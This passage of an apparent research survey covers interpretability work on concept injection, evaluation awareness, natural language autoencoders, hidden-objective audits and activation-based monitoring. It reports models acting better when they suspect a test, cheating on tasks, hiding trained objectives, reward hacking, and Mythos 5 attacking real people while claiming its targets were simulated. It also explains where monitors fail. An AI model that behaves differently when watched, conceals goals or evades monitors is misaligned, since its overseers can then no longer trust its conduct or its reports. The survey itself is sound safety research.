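Lederman and Mahowald question how much models can tell about an injection they detect. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported injections in 53.9% of coherent replies but named the concept correctly in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, a vector for algorithms should more often have led to a guess like "mathematics".

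Three other results separate noticing from naming:

- When the model's earlier reply was the concept word instead of "Ok.", correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection by at most 11.4.
- When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed. For injections in middle and later layers, it mentioned the concept much less often.
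- Qwen gave wrong names about 12 words into its reply. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20, and about 43 words at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct names to the continuing injection, which later pushes the model's words toward the concept. They compare this to the view of psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people often sense that something has affected them but make up an explanation for it.

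Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely mostly on different mechanisms. When they started Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than the one in detection. Gemma can therefore have information about an injected concept even when, without that opening, it would have reported detecting nothing.

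The separation is not complete, though. Gemma detected some concepts almost every time and others never, and Zou's models rarely located random vectors of the same length. Detection therefore depends on the vector's content, even if the model can't identify it. Some of Gemma's carriers are also specific to the concept, and resetting all the carriers reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 38.3%. Zou's models could also locate a vector, not just detect that something had changed.

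Information about the concept can also remain after the injection stops. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped injecting before the model began its reply and still found signs of which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald cite this result and respond that these traces may persist without being available to whatever process detects the anomaly.

Training can improve both detection and naming. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model that then detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Difficulty naming concepts is therefore not a fixed limit of language models, but fine-tuning may have created a mechanism that the original model lacked.

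## Feature readings in audits and pre-release tests

In a concept injection experiment, researchers know which concept they added, so they can check whether the model reports it correctly. Developers who audit a model before release usually have no such known answer to check their feature readings against. Among other things, they look for signs that the model recognizes that they are testing it, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could behave worse in ordinary use without the test results showing it.

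### Suppressing the recognition of a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for test awareness from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%, so some of its good behavior seems to have depended on whatever the vector represents. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behavior and injecting it reduced such behavior.

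Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the Sonnet case as one where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its vectors without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the calculation, which uses two prompts:

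v = h(prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing) − h(matched control prompt)

Like the Assistant axis, this vector captures everything that differs between its two conditions. Those differences include the general topic of testing and perhaps some of the caution associated with text about AI safety. If subtracting the vector removes that caution directly, misbehavior will rise even if the model never relied on recognizing the test. A useful check would be to subtract the vector during conversations that don't resemble tests. If the vector represents only recognition of a test, behavior there should stay the same.

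Test recognition has become more common. Hobbhahn reports rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

### How often models recognize tests

The most recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites earlier AISI results for Opus 4.6. Both sets of figures come from the models' behavior or written reasoning, not from features. Only the last row of the table uses internal readings.

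| Model | Measure | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% | 72% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated | 2.3% | 11% |
| Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal readings connect test awareness to a choice | 43% | 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1), 32% (Opus 5) |

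Opus 4.6 could usually identify a test but rarely mentioned it. This gap, shown in the first two rows, is the main reason for looking inside the model. A rate like 96% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes genuine use for a test, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would score just as high.

The last row comes from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains the scoring. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The model may also recognize a test in transcripts that score from 2 to 5, so 43% is not the share of transcripts in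 which it recognized one. The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's choices.

### Translating activations into sentences

A score for test awareness requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that instead describes an activation in ordinary English. Its two parts are both made from copies of the model under study.

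The first part, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word's input vector and writes a short description of h. The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from. It uses the description to produce an estimate ĥ of h. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

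The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude-written summaries of the text that precedes each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting from the style it learned in that training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is in their meaning and not in a hidden code.

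The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and test the resulting hypotheses by other methods. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

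### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction cannot show that a description is true. The reconstructor needs enough information to pick out the right activation, but not information about what that activation does.

In one example, a description has two clauses: that the state is active on words such as "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor. The second affects the score only through how its wording changes the estimate ĥ. With made-up numbers, the first clause alone might give a squared error of 0.30. Adding the true explanation might lower the error to 0.29, while adding a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might happen to lower it to 0.28. Training would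 then favor the false explanation.

Some of the Anthropic results fit this argument. Deleting true statements from the descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this order is expected if the score rewards closeness to the right topic. The rate of false statements also stayed about the same throughout training. All the deleted statements were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about statements describing the model's own processing.

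The argument is convincing about the reconstruction score but weaker against the Anthropic case studies, which also rely on interventions. In one, a system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and reconstructed an activation from each version. Steering with the difference between the two reconstructions made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector did.

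The edit never mentioned odd numbers as the answer to give, so the vector probably changed something before the model chose a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector could work like an added sentence in the prompt, and that the state might represent the task's instructions or a disposition toward certain outputs. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not which of these descriptions is correct.

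They recommend making the same kind of edit to any clause that explains what a state does. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as predicted.

### "This is artificial" or "I am being tested"

The dispute matters most for test awareness, because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

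Small errors add up under the 50-token rule. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Ordinary programming sessions give a better idea of the error rate, and the measure flagged 2 of 50 of them. The measure also underestimated awareness in a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote about being tested more often than the sampled descriptions mentioned testing, partly because few of the 50 tokens fell near those remarks.

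To check what the measure tracks, the researchers changed how likely the model was to suspect a test:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use.
- They steered toward and away from test awareness with the vectors from the Opus 4.6 audit.
- They had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

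The measure generally moved as predicted, though several differences for rewritten prompts were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would also move this way. The chemistry question, for example, looks like an exam question whether Anthropic is testing Claude or a student has pasted in homework. On this reading, the state represents a kind of text rather than the model's own situation of being tested.

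Some descriptions support the reading about the text. One description that counted as aware was that a task matched the format of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Both flagged programming sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure seems to respond partly to tests as a topic. Other descriptions seem to combine the two readings. One from the blackmail test was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But the verbalizer is a version of Claude, so "me" may come from its writing habits.

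Better-matched cases could distinguish these interpretations. If a student asks for help with an old exam question, a state for artificial text should be active and a state for being tested should not. If developers reuse a genuine conversation as a test and tell the model so, the state for being tested should be active and the state for artificial text should not. Asking the model to check the wording of a test for *another* model would help distinguish a state for being tested from one for the topic of testing.

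*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a behavioral test that comes close to such a comparison. Two Anthropic models attempted a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The task was equally artificial in both conditions, so artificiality alone doesn't explain the change in Fable 5.2. The line might just have suggested that cheating was unwelcome, and peralice describes the work as tentative. Measuring the test-awareness vector in both conditions would show whether its activation changes when the line is added.

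A model's written claims that a situation is unreal are also unreliable. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A feature active on the words "this is a simulation" could therefore accompany a justification for the attack without representing anything the model uses to decide whether people are real.

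### Finding an objective the model was trained to hide

Auditors can check their readings against a known answer if researchers first train a specific objective into the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes such a test. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and a reluctance to advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, using methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data.

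Lindsey and colleagues often found features for reward models active on the token that opens the Assistant's turn, before the model began its answer. Going by their labels, these features are world-directed, since they are about reward models. They become evidence about the model when they are active in a conversation about something else, such as a request for a recipe.

Whether a dictionary contains such features depends heavily on its training text. In a later Anthropic study, an AI auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The auditor may therefore have used the first SAE mainly to search for incriminating documents.

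Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an NLA and an SAE they trained only on general text. AI auditors equipped with the NLA found the cause of the behavior without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the exercise. It had features for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the bias that connected them. The NLA mostly helped the auditors identify the common cause and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

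The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could have mentioned it without reading it from the activation. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because an NLA for a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A stronger check would be to give the verbalizer activations from a normal Claude 3.5 Haiku. If its explanations still referred to reward-model bias, that information would be coming from the verbalizer itself.

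Šekrst and Geld add that auditors of an ordinary model have no planted objective to compare with. The advice to confirm every description by other means is therefore hardest to follow for hidden objectives and deception, the cases that matter most.

### Internal readings in monitoring

Developers are using internal readings because the alternatives are getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely toward safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of the reasoning happens internally. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs internal readings to investigate incidents, because the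 cause often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

AISI has similar concerns. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's pre-release tests that many properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic is starting to base monitors of models in use on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. False alarms alone would be a serious problem. A monitor that flagged 4% of harmless conversations, the same rate at which the test-awareness measure flagged programming sessions, would flag 40,000 in every million.

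Researchers are also improving other kinds of reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version of the Jacobian lens that groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

A monitor can also look for one kind of behavior, much as OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature separated misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The signal could be a form of self-knowledge, as the title implies, or it could represent the exploit itself or cheating in general. If it were equally strong when the model read about another agent's cheating,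 it would not be specific to the model's own conduct. The probes could still be useful to developers, who need only a signal that reliably accompanies the behavior.
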